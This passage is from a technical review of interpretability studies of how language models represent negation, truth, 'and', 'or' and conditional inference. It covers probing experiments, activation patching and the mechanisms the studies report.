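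They scored models on accuracy and on sensitivity to negation. A model is accurate on a negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog". It is sensitive to negation if adding "not" shifts the difference between the two logits towards "dog", even if "frog" stays ahead. For example, if "frog" leads by 6 points in the affirmative prompt and by 1 point in the negated one, the model is sensitive to negation but its answer is still wrong.

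| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

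Adding "not" nearly always shifts the output in the right direction (sensitivity is 95–98%), but the shift is often too small to change the answer. Accuracy on negated prompts is therefore only 45–58%, about what guessing between two answers would give. Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts a tiny shift as much as a large one.

### Shortcut heads

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads in the later layers, which raise the score of "frog" whether or not the prompt contains "not". To disable a head, they let each position attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content, so that the head could not bring in information from other words. When they disabled all attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network.

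These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. Even so, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads can't explain all the errors. Their bias may begin early in training. In saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

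The researchers also looked for the components that process "not" correctly. By layer 4, they could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy. The useful heads and the shortcut heads are therefore only a few layers apart.

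Zhou and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the useful heads contribute. They applied the network's final conversion into token scores directly to the heads' output. The output raised the score of "solid" after "not a gas" and of "America" after "not in Asia". They then used another language model to classify the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens at each layer from 10 to 18. By its classifications, a token related to "not Y" was among the highest in more than 80% of examples, and a token related to Y was among the lowest in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network uses both mechanisms and that construction is more important.

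The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an example counts if just one of up to 90 tokens is suitable. Running the same prompts without "not" would show how many suitable tokens appear anyway. The evidence from the later layers is also patchy. The researchers examined MLP features by hand for about 20 prompts and found interpretable features that promote a suitable answer for eight of them.

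### How often models repeat the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a suitable answer to the negated question.

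On negated versions of questions each model had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3-27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1-8B. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Some of these repetitions may occur because few people ask questions like what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating "not" as a typing error. The questions were screened for grammar and ambiguity but deliberately not for whether they sounded natural, and the paper has no human baseline for them.

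Two patterns are harder to explain this way. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and did worse when one of those was the answer they had to avoid. For example, if a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country, it will usually be right for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

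### The negation signal

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four open models, using only cases in which the model had successfully changed its answer. In Gemma 3-12B, they traced the effect of "not" by patching the information that attention moves between groups of words. In layers 8–11, the most important path ran from "not" to words such as "the capital of", which specify the kind of answer. In layers 22–25, information moved from these and other words to the last position. The direct path from "not" to the last position had almost no effect.

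Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each original question at the last position from the vector for its negated version at the same point. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction for questions about capitals, colours and people. In layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal.

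Removing the signal undid much of the negation. Subtracting the mean difference once, in layer 24, returned Gemma 3-12B to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The outputs of later attention heads and MLPs also moved back towards their values for the original question. The same intervention had less effect in other models, raising the rate from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and leaving it unchanged in Llama 3.1-8B. The choice of layer partly explains this, since a follow-up at layer 14 of Llama did shift the model's preference towards the original answer.

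Three changes follow the signal:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to the word they retrieve it from, such as "Spain". One head in layer 31 reduced its attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Some MLP neurons favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris".

To test these components, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the original question. This closed 35.2% of the gap in answer preference between the negated and original questions, while resetting random components closed 2.2%. Doubling the neurons' changes from those values made the original answer far less probable and the alternative slightly less probable. The neurons therefore seem to work more by lowering the original answer's probability than by raising the alternative's.

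When a model repeated its original answer, the same changes were weaker. The attention of the head in layer 31 then fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger changes when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the training benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the other five. So the model had a working mechanism, but it was often too weak.

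Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found a similar direction in a different task. They averaged the differences between negated and affirmative sentences in six models, then added the resulting vector while the model translated an affirmative sentence. This usually negated the translation, and subtracting the vector from a negated sentence usually removed the negation. In Gemma 3-12B, adding the vector worked for 99% of English sentences and subtracting it for 95%, whereas random directions typically had no effect. A vector computed from English sentences alone also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Subtraction also reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 cases where a negated Chinese sentence was translated into English with a word such as "unwilling", so the vector does more than control the word "not".

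This is better evidence of generalisation than the MoNLI experiments provided, though it concerns translation, which requires a model to preserve a negation but not to draw any conclusion from it.

Results are less clear for GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest effects in a few heads in layers 4–6 of 12. But the study counts the model as failing when "not" makes the original continuation less probable, which is often the correct response to negation. Disabling the heads also had opposite effects on the study's own sentences and on an outside benchmark. The study is therefore evidence that these heads matter for negated sentences, but not that they compute negation correctly. For negation tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of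 In-Context Learning* (2026) locates the most influential heads in the middle to late layers of GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B.

### Comparing the two accounts

Zhou's and Yoon's groups describe nearly the same mechanism. Information about "not" first moves to the words it modifies, then middle-layer attention passes it to the last position, and later MLPs help select an answer. Both groups found suppression as well as promotion, and both found that the mechanism is active even when the answer is wrong. They also found key steps at similar layers. Zhou and colleagues located the key attention in Llama-3.1-8B around layer 14, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the signal from the instruction-tuned version had the largest effect at layer 13.

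Zhou and colleagues argue that the network promotes a representation of "not Y", which depends on Y. Yoon and colleagues argue instead that it promotes the right category together with a favoured member of it, and that the choice depends little on which answer the model has to exclude. Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to separate shortcut heads that override the negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the weakness of the negation mechanism itself.

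Differences between the prompts may explain some of this. "Amphibian" names a class with many members, so there is no single answer to suppress, and a contrasting class such as "mammal" is easy to find. "The capital of Spain" refers to one city, which the network retrieves strongly, and the phrase has no natural opposite. Suppression should therefore matter more in Yoon and colleagues' prompts. Their main results also come from a model trained as an assistant, while Zhou and colleagues used base models.

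The methods also differ. Zhou and colleagues looked for words that fit "not Y" in the output of attention heads, but a word the network usually favours as an alternative would also pass that test. For example, "America" fits "not in Asia", but it could also be the network's usual answer when a prompt excludes a continent. To tell which, researchers would have to exclude America instead and see whether the promoted word changes. Yoon and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the neurons tended to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differed. Neither group has applied its method to the other's prompts, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is real.

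On either account, the result is narrower than logical negation. "Not a gas" is true of liquids as well as solids, but the heads promoted the word "solid". A network that turns "not Y" into a typical alternative can complete these prompts correctly without representing everything that "not Y" allows.

### Why adding a vector is not logical negation

Classical negation swaps true and false, so two negations cancel. The negation signal adds a fixed vector, which always moves the state in the same direction, so it does not swap true and false by itself.

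Suppose a network represented truth by one number, +3 for true and −3 for false. Adding −6 turns +3 into −3, as it should. But it turns −3 into −9, when the negation of a false statement should be at +3. Adding −6 twice to a true statement gives −9 as well, instead of returning it to +3. In general, if h is the original state and v the added vector, then

(h + v) + v = h + 2v,

which equals h only if v is zero.

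An operation that reverses the sign would work. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents truth, and h·u is the position of h along it, the operation is

N(h) = h − 2(h·u)u.

This reverses the sign of h's component along u and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Applying it twice restores the original sign, so N(N(h)) = h. The size of the change depends on h, whereas adding a fixed vector changes every h by the same amount.

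Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, made a similar argument before transformers existed. They divided a word's vector into a domain, such as colour, and a value, such as blue. "Not blue" should keep the domain and reverse the value, so "not" should be an operation rather than a vector. They also wanted each negation to weaken the value, because "not bad" is less positive than "good". Their operation multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.8, two negations leave 0.64 of the original value, so "not not good" is a weaker form of "good".

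Yoon and colleagues' findings resemble only the first half of this proposal. The network largely preserves the category of the answer, but the preference among candidates moves towards a favourite instead of reversing.

The negation signal could still be part of a correct computation if it works as a flag. The network would store the content of a sentence and the presence of "not" separately, and later layers would combine them. A sentence with at most one "not" is true if its content is true and the flag is off, or if its content is false and the flag is on. An MLP can compute this combination. This may take several layers, which would fit the finding in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) that truth probes trained on affirmative sentences give reversed results on negated ones in early layers but not in middle ones.

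A simple flag for "not" fails on "It is not the case that Madrid is not the capital of Spain", because it has the same value for one "not" as for two. The network needs another step, such as cancelling the two negations before setting the flag or tracking whether their number is odd or even. No formula of linear temporal logic can express that a token occurs an even number of times, so the transformers that Li and Cotterell matched to such formulas cannot handle chains of negations of unlimited length. This limit does not affect sentences with only two negations.

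### Tests of double negation

No published study seems to have traced double negation through a language model's activations. Al Mofael and colleagues list it as future work. Zhou and colleagues used only one negation per prompt, as did Yoon and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues added their vector only to affirmative sentences.

Some of the interventions come close to testing double negation. Nguyen and colleagues had to multiply their vector by 2, 4 or 6 to change a translation, so even numbers of copies did not cancel out. Similarly, when Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in the selected neurons, Gemma moved further from its original answer. These results confirm that a stronger signal means more negation. They don't show what happens when a sentence contains two negations, because the network may process a second "not" differently from a stronger signal for the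 first.

A direct test would compare the negation signal in sentences with zero, one and two negations. If the signal for two negations is about as strong as for one, or twice as strong, any cancelling must happen elsewhere or later in the network. If it is near zero, the network has probably already cancelled the negations. Researchers could then replace the activations for the outer "not" with those from a sentence without it, and check whether the answer changes as it should under classical logic.

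Behavioural tests need careful wording, because two negatives do not always cancel in ordinary language. *From No to Know* (2025) gives the example "I ain't got no money" from African American Vernacular English, in which the second negative reinforces the first. A model that treats this sentence as negative is therefore correct.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, avoided this problem with sentences about a farmer and a cow:

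- The farmer owned a cow.
- The farmer didn't own a cow.
- It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow.

Each one preceded the sentence "It was away on the meadow". "It" can refer to the cow only if there is one, so the continuation makes sense after the plain statement and after the double negation. The researchers compared the probabilities that six models assigned to the continuation in each case.

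All six models gave the continuation a higher probability after the plain statement than after the single negation. Three did not consistently favor the double negation over the single one, and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B favored the single negation. People chose the double negation reliably more often than chance, though less consistently than they chose the plain statement.

The models may have made these errors only because the doubly negated sentence is long and unusual. To check this, Zhu and colleagues began the continuation with "In fact". Most models then correctly preferred the double negation to the single one, but all six also wrongly preferred the single negation to the plain statement. People's choices remained stable. The models seem to have relied on which phrases tend to occur together. They were small or old even in early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about stronger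 models. The failure to cancel two negations also doesn't suggest that a model uses intuitionistic negation, because the models' preferences changed when "In fact" was added, and those words don't affect what can be proved.

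## Whether truth is represented consistently under "not", "and" and "or"

In classical logic, "not" makes a true statement false and a false one true, and the truth values of two statements determine whether joining them with "and" or "or" gives a true statement. A network that worked this way would need an internal state that represents whether a whole sentence is true, and this state would have to be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", which are both true. Researchers have used probes to look for such a truth direction in networks' activations, and the word "not" has caused much of their difficulty.

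### Contrast pairs and the first failures

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds a candidate direction without any labels. Researchers attach "yes" to one copy of a yes-or-no question and "no" to another, and run the network on both. They then train a probe so that its outputs for the two copies, p₁ and p₂, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Training minimises

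(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the outputs add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out giving 0.5 every time.

CCS trains a probe to follow the rule from classical logic that exactly one member of each pair is true, so a probe that follows this rule can't show that the network does. The training objective also isn't specific to truth, because other properties that one member of each pair has and the other lacks can satisfy it.

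In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a supervised method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which trains a small neural network on labelled statements. They used LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work. Neither method generalised well. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, for example, failed on negated versions of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also gave conceptual reasons to expect such methods to fail even if language models have beliefs.

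Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that part of the problem was the data, so they wrote simpler statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-13B in layer 13, at the full stop. True and false statements separated clearly within each set, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between sets. The directions were roughly at right angles for plain and negated sentences about cities, and roughly opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y".

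Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The network might have no truth direction, only features such as the association between a city and its country. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. They favoured the third, partly because probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better.

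### Truth and polarity as two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), turned the third explanation into a specific account with two directions. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside the average activation, the topic and the mere presence of "not", the activation h is

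h = t·G + t·p·P

G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction that depends on polarity. For simplicity, we assume they are at right angles. Four sentences show what each direction represents.

| Sentence | t | p | t·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

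The last column is the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed. It is +1 whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France, and −1 whenever it mentions Paris and Japan. P could therefore reflect only how closely two words are associated. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *how well do truth probes generalise* suggested "close association" as such a feature.

For affirmative sentences p is 1, so h = t(G + P). A probe that takes the average true activation minus the average false one finds the direction w = G + P, up to scale. For negated sentences h = t(G − P), and the probe's score is

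w·h = t(G + P)·(G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

A score is correct if it has the same sign as t. For negated sentences, this requires G to be longer than P. If G has length 2 and P has length 1, affirmative sentences score 5t and negated ones 3t, so the probe works on both. If the lengths are swapped, negated sentences score −3t, so the probe classifies true ones as false and false ones as true. If the lengths are equal, negated sentences score zero, and the probe does no better than chance on them.

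Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences removes the problem. True affirmative sentences contribute +P to the average and true negated ones contribute −P, so P cancels and the probe learns G. P also cancels when CCS pairs a statement with its negation, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. If the plain statement has the activation tG + tP, its negation has −tG + tP, and their difference is 2tG.

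### How the balance changes from layer to layer

The account also predicts the angle between the truth directions for plain and negated sentences, which are G + P and G − P. The cosine of that angle is

(|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²)

Marks and Tegmark found that this angle changes between layers of LLaMA-13B. In layer 6 the activations carried little information about truth. In layer 8 the two directions appeared opposite, which is what the formula gives when only P is present. By layer 10 they were at right angles, which means G had become as long as P.

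Poulis and colleagues followed the same change through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layer 7, the P direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the G direction about 10%. In layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers G's share became larger than P's as P's declined.

Poulis and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, but by the middle layers they generalised well. As the formula would suggest, the probes failed where P's share of the variance was much larger than G's and recovered after G's share had risen to a similar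 level, although shares of variance are not squared lengths and so don't fit directly into the formula.

Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition. On this reading, the network first retrieves whether Paris belongs with France and only later combines the result with "not". Zhou and colleagues found, however, that information about "not" reaches the negated word early.

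A high probe score on negated sentences alone does not show that this combination has happened. If every sentence in a dataset contains "not", p is always −1 and truth is the opposite of t·p, so a probe trained on that dataset can read P, reverse the sign and be right every time. Evidence for G has to come from one probe that works on both affirmative and negated sentences.

### Differences between models

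Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that models also differ in whether they have a consistent truth direction, even in their middle layers. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which probes generalised to negation (of 6) |
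|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Probes generalised more often in more capable models, where the kind of probe also made little difference. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that the model, rather than the probing method, caused the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. They also checked that their probes did not find a truth direction in an untrained model. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

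The table may overstate how well the smaller models do, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success. A probe that ranks a true statement above a false one only 55% of the time would pass, even though it is too unreliable to use for telling true statements from false ones.

Their choice of layer is a second problem. For each model they used the layer where true and false statements separated best, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found G and P evenly matched at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. Near that balance, a small difference between topics can decide whether the probe's score is positive or negative, so success on four topics out of six is about what one might expect even from a model that represents negation consistently a few layers later. The 70B models may have reached G by the layer chosen for them, or they may really be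 more consistent. Running the comparison at every layer would show which.

Training also makes a difference. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with later versions of the same models. The fine-tuned versions had learned from example conversations to act as assistants. Laubrock used a statistic called d′ to measure how well a probe or an answer separates true from false. Zero means no separation, a negative value means that true and false are reversed, and the maximum in this experiment was 4.54.

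| Measure on negated statements | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on plain statements | −1.28 | +0.69 | −1.43 | +3.05 |
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

In both base models, the direction that separates true from false plain statements sorted negated statements the wrong way, as it does when P dominates. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe sorted them correctly. Two other base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, judged the negated statements perfectly before any fine-tuning, so a model can learn to handle a single "not" from ordinary text.

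Probes fitted to the negated statements themselves decoded truth perfectly in all six base models Laubrock tested. Laubrock concludes that the base models already combined the fact with the negation but did not use the result when answering. The probes don't establish this, because a probe fitted only to negated statements can succeed by reading P with its sign reversed. The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus may therefore have had no usable G.

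Laubrock's patching experiments suggest that the two models differ here. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model produced 82% of the improvement in its answers, although the later layers were unchanged. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how the network encoded the negated statement. In Apertus, the same step produced at most 23%, while copying the activations at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced 96% by layer 10. The improvement may come from requests in the fine-tuning data to judge whether something is true or false. There were 2,685 of these for OLMo 2 and an estimated 2,300 for Apertus.

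### "And" and "or"

Marks and Tegmark built compound sentences by putting two statements about cities into the patterns "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …". By design, half of the sentences of each type are true. Bao and colleagues tested similar sentences on Llama-3.1-8B, using probes trained only on single statements. All the probes scored above 0.5 on both connectives. The probes did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations), and Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

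These scores are weaker evidence about logic than they appear to be. Suppose the network computes neither connective and the probe just adds the truth values of the two parts, t₁ and t₂.

| Parts | t₁ + t₂ | "And" sentence | "Or" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | true | true |
| One true, one false | 0 | false | true |
| Both false | −2 | false | false |

Every true "and" sentence has a higher sum than every false one, and the same holds for "or". AUROC depends only on the ranking, so this probe would score a perfect 1 on each dataset even if the network represented "and" and "or" identically.

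A probe can do fairly well by reading only one of the parts. In Marks and Tegmark's "and" sentences, each part is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%. The second part is therefore true in every true sentence and in 41% of false ones. A probe that reads only the second part ranks a true sentence above a false one in 59% of comparisons and ties them in the other 41%, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. The figure for "or" is the same, so a threshold of 0.5 is very low by comparison.

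Ordinary English may also explain the gap between the connectives, because "either … or" often excludes the case in which both parts are true. With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, that case makes up 17% of the true "or" sentences. A model that treated those sentences as false would reach an AUROC of only about 0.91, even though it was reading "or" in a normal way.

The informative test sentences have one true part and one false part. "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Japan" is false, while the version with "either … or" is true, although the parts sum to zero in both if true counts as +1 and false as −1. If a network represents the truth value of the whole sentence, one probe with one threshold should put these two sentences on opposite sides. That result would not favour classical logic over LP or Belnap–Dunn logic, because all three assign the same truth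 values to such sentences. A two-class probe cannot classify a sentence as neither true nor false, which is one reason to use more than two classes, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Counting, arithmetic and other kinds of truth

Truth directions seem to depend on where the truth of a statement comes from, which makes no difference in a truth table. Poulis and colleagues added sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and equations with one, two or three operations.

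In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple facts worked on negated facts and on facts joined by "and", but their scores dropped sharply on the five-city sentences. Training on harder examples did not help much. A probe trained on two-city sentences had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city sentences, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city sentences. Scores began to drop with lists of three cities. With only two cities, a model can check each one instead of counting, and the probes treated such sentences much like "and" sentences.

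Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual sentences, which is surprisingly high given how different the material is. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these questions correctly. A probe can't find a truth value that the network hasn't computed in the forward pass. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the model's arithmetic more than how it represents truth, although the score of 0.82 on five-city sentences shows that it had some information about the right answer. The harder sentences were also longer.

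The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. With the question, probes trained on arithmetic generalised better to facts, and the score for those trained on two-operation equations rose to 0.96. Asking for a judgment may lead the network to compute a true-or-false answer in a common format, which would be of little use when the prompt contains only the statement.

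Poulis and colleagues also describe a 2026 proposal by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues that language models encode truth along directions ranging from those that apply to many kinds of statement to those that apply to only a few, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth. "Paris is in France", "Paris is in France or it is not" and "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" are all true, but for different reasons. If Ying and colleagues are right, a probe trained on geography is poorly suited to testing whether a network treats instances of excluded middle as true, since these are true because of their logical form. Training probes on more varied material may help. According to the same review, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single task generalised poorly, but those trained on more than 40 datasets did better.

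### Why exclusive or matters

Truth under negation is an exclusive or: a sentence with at most one "not" is true if its content is true or it contains "not", but not both. No linear probe can compute this from the two ingredients. Suppose the probe adds a if the content is true, b if the sentence contains "not", and a constant c. The four possible scores are

- c, for false content without "not"
- a + c, for true content without "not"
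- b + c, for false content with "not"
- a + b + c, for true content with "not"

The first and last sentences are false, so their scores should be negative, and the middle two scores should be positive. But both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, which can't be both negative and positive. If a network only stored the content and the "not" on separate directions, no linear probe could read truth across both kinds of sentence. So if G works, some earlier layer must have combined the two nonlinearly. "And" and "or" don't require this step, which is another reason good probe scores on them are weak evidence.

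Networks seem to form exclusive ors even where they don't need them, which weakens this argument that they compute negation. In a 2024 experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, half of the statements about cities began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on layer 14 could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not", though this combination has no obvious use. The network's size alone doesn't explain the result. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes still detected "Alice" and "not" separately, but they detected the exclusive or with at most 75% accuracy, which a probe for ordinary "or" would also reach.

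Such features can also disturb probes for other properties. Let p stand for the speaker instead of polarity, with +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. If the network encodes the exclusive or of truth and speaker along P, a probe trained only on Alice's sentences finds G + P, and its score on Bob's sentences is again t(|G|² − |P|²). If G and P were equally long, the probe would fail completely on Bob's sentences. In the experiment, truth probes transferred well from Alice to Bob but less well from plain to negated sentences. This means P was shorter for the speaker than for "not", so the network represented "not" differently from an arbitrary label.

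Researchers disagree about why networks contain these combinations. They could be a side effect of the same attention heads or neurons helping to encode two features. Each feature then looks slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can pick up this small but regular difference. In simulations with small random networks, exclusive ors appeared when the input stored each feature many times over, but not when it stored each feature once. The exclusive or of "Alice" and "not" was also faint, which fits this explanation. When the directions in the activations were ordered by how much the data vary along them (the principal components), "not" dominated the first and "Alice" the third, while the exclusive or became visible only from about the sixth.

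These combinations could also be useful. A network has to combine other features with "not" to handle negation, and doing this for every feature may be simpler than selecting the cases that matter. Early layers might likewise compute many combinations in case later layers use them. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither requires the network to form every combination. There are 2ⁿ exclusive ors of n features, and a theorem by Forster implies that making all of them linearly decodable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough to do this for no more than 24 features.

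### Whether models use the truth direction

Changing the activation along G can show whether the network uses it, whereas finding G with a probe does not decide between these explanations. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B a list of statements about Spanish words, all labelled TRUE or FALSE except the last, which the model had to label. They added or subtracted a truth vector in the model's activations at the end of that statement, in layers 7 to 13. In their results, an effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

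| Source of the vector | Making false statements "TRUE" | Making true statements "FALSE" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Plain and negated city statements | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The vector from plain and negated statements had the strongest effect. It moved the average prediction for true statements from a 77% probability of TRUE to a 92% probability of FALSE. On the two-direction account, plain statements give G + P, while plain and negated statements together give G alone. Removing P made the intervention stronger, so the model's judgments seem to depend on G. However, the last row is a reason for caution, because that vector had much of the effect of the plain-statement vector even though it came from text that ended in a probable or improbable word, with no labels for truth.

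The Spanish statements were also all affirmative. Truth and t·p are the same for affirmative sentences, so these statements can't show that the network uses G to judge a sentence containing "not". Context is a harder test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) placed affirmed or negated premises before a statement and probed the statement itself. The premises changed the probe's output, as they should if that output reflects what the model takes to be true, but sometimes they did so even when they were irrelevant to the statement.

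Laubrock intervened on negated statements by shifting the activation at the answer position along the direction that separates true ones from false ones. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved the answers the right way by more than shifts along control directions did. In the base models, the effect was small and no greater than expected by chance. Laubrock treats the result as a consistency check rather than independent proof, because in a model that answers correctly, the direction for truth and the direction for the answer "True" are nearly the same by the last position.

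## How models apply "if … then" rules

Even a network with a reliable truth direction needs a way to infer true conclusions from true premises. For conditionals, the basic step is modus ponens, which infers B from "if A then B" and A. Researchers have traced this kind of inference most completely in small networks trained on a single logic task.

### A network that checks truth assignments

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of clauses such as "A or B" or "not-A or B", and the network has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Both of these clauses are true if B is true. Adding "A or not-B" and "not-A or not-B" makes the list unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false.

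The task is close to inference because "not-A or B" is the material conditional "if A then B", and in classical logic a conclusion follows from premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true.

The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of new ones correctly. In the first layer, attention combines the two parts of each clause into one vector. In the second, attention collects the clauses at the last position, where 34 MLP neurons perform most of the computation. Five variables allow 2⁵ = 32 assignments, and each neuron responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. All 34 neurons raise the score for "satisfiable", and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the network give that answer. The network therefore checks a truth table in parallel and combines the results with something like "or".

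Palumbo and colleagues tested this account by writing it as a program and substituting parts of the program for parts of the network. The program identified the clauses perfectly. Its simplest version mispredicted which of the 34 neurons were active for about 31% of formulas, but substituting its predictions changed the final answer for only about 0.3%. That low figure depends on setting the active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this adjustment, about 13% of answers changed. The truth-table account therefore explains the network's answers better than the behavior of its individual neurons.

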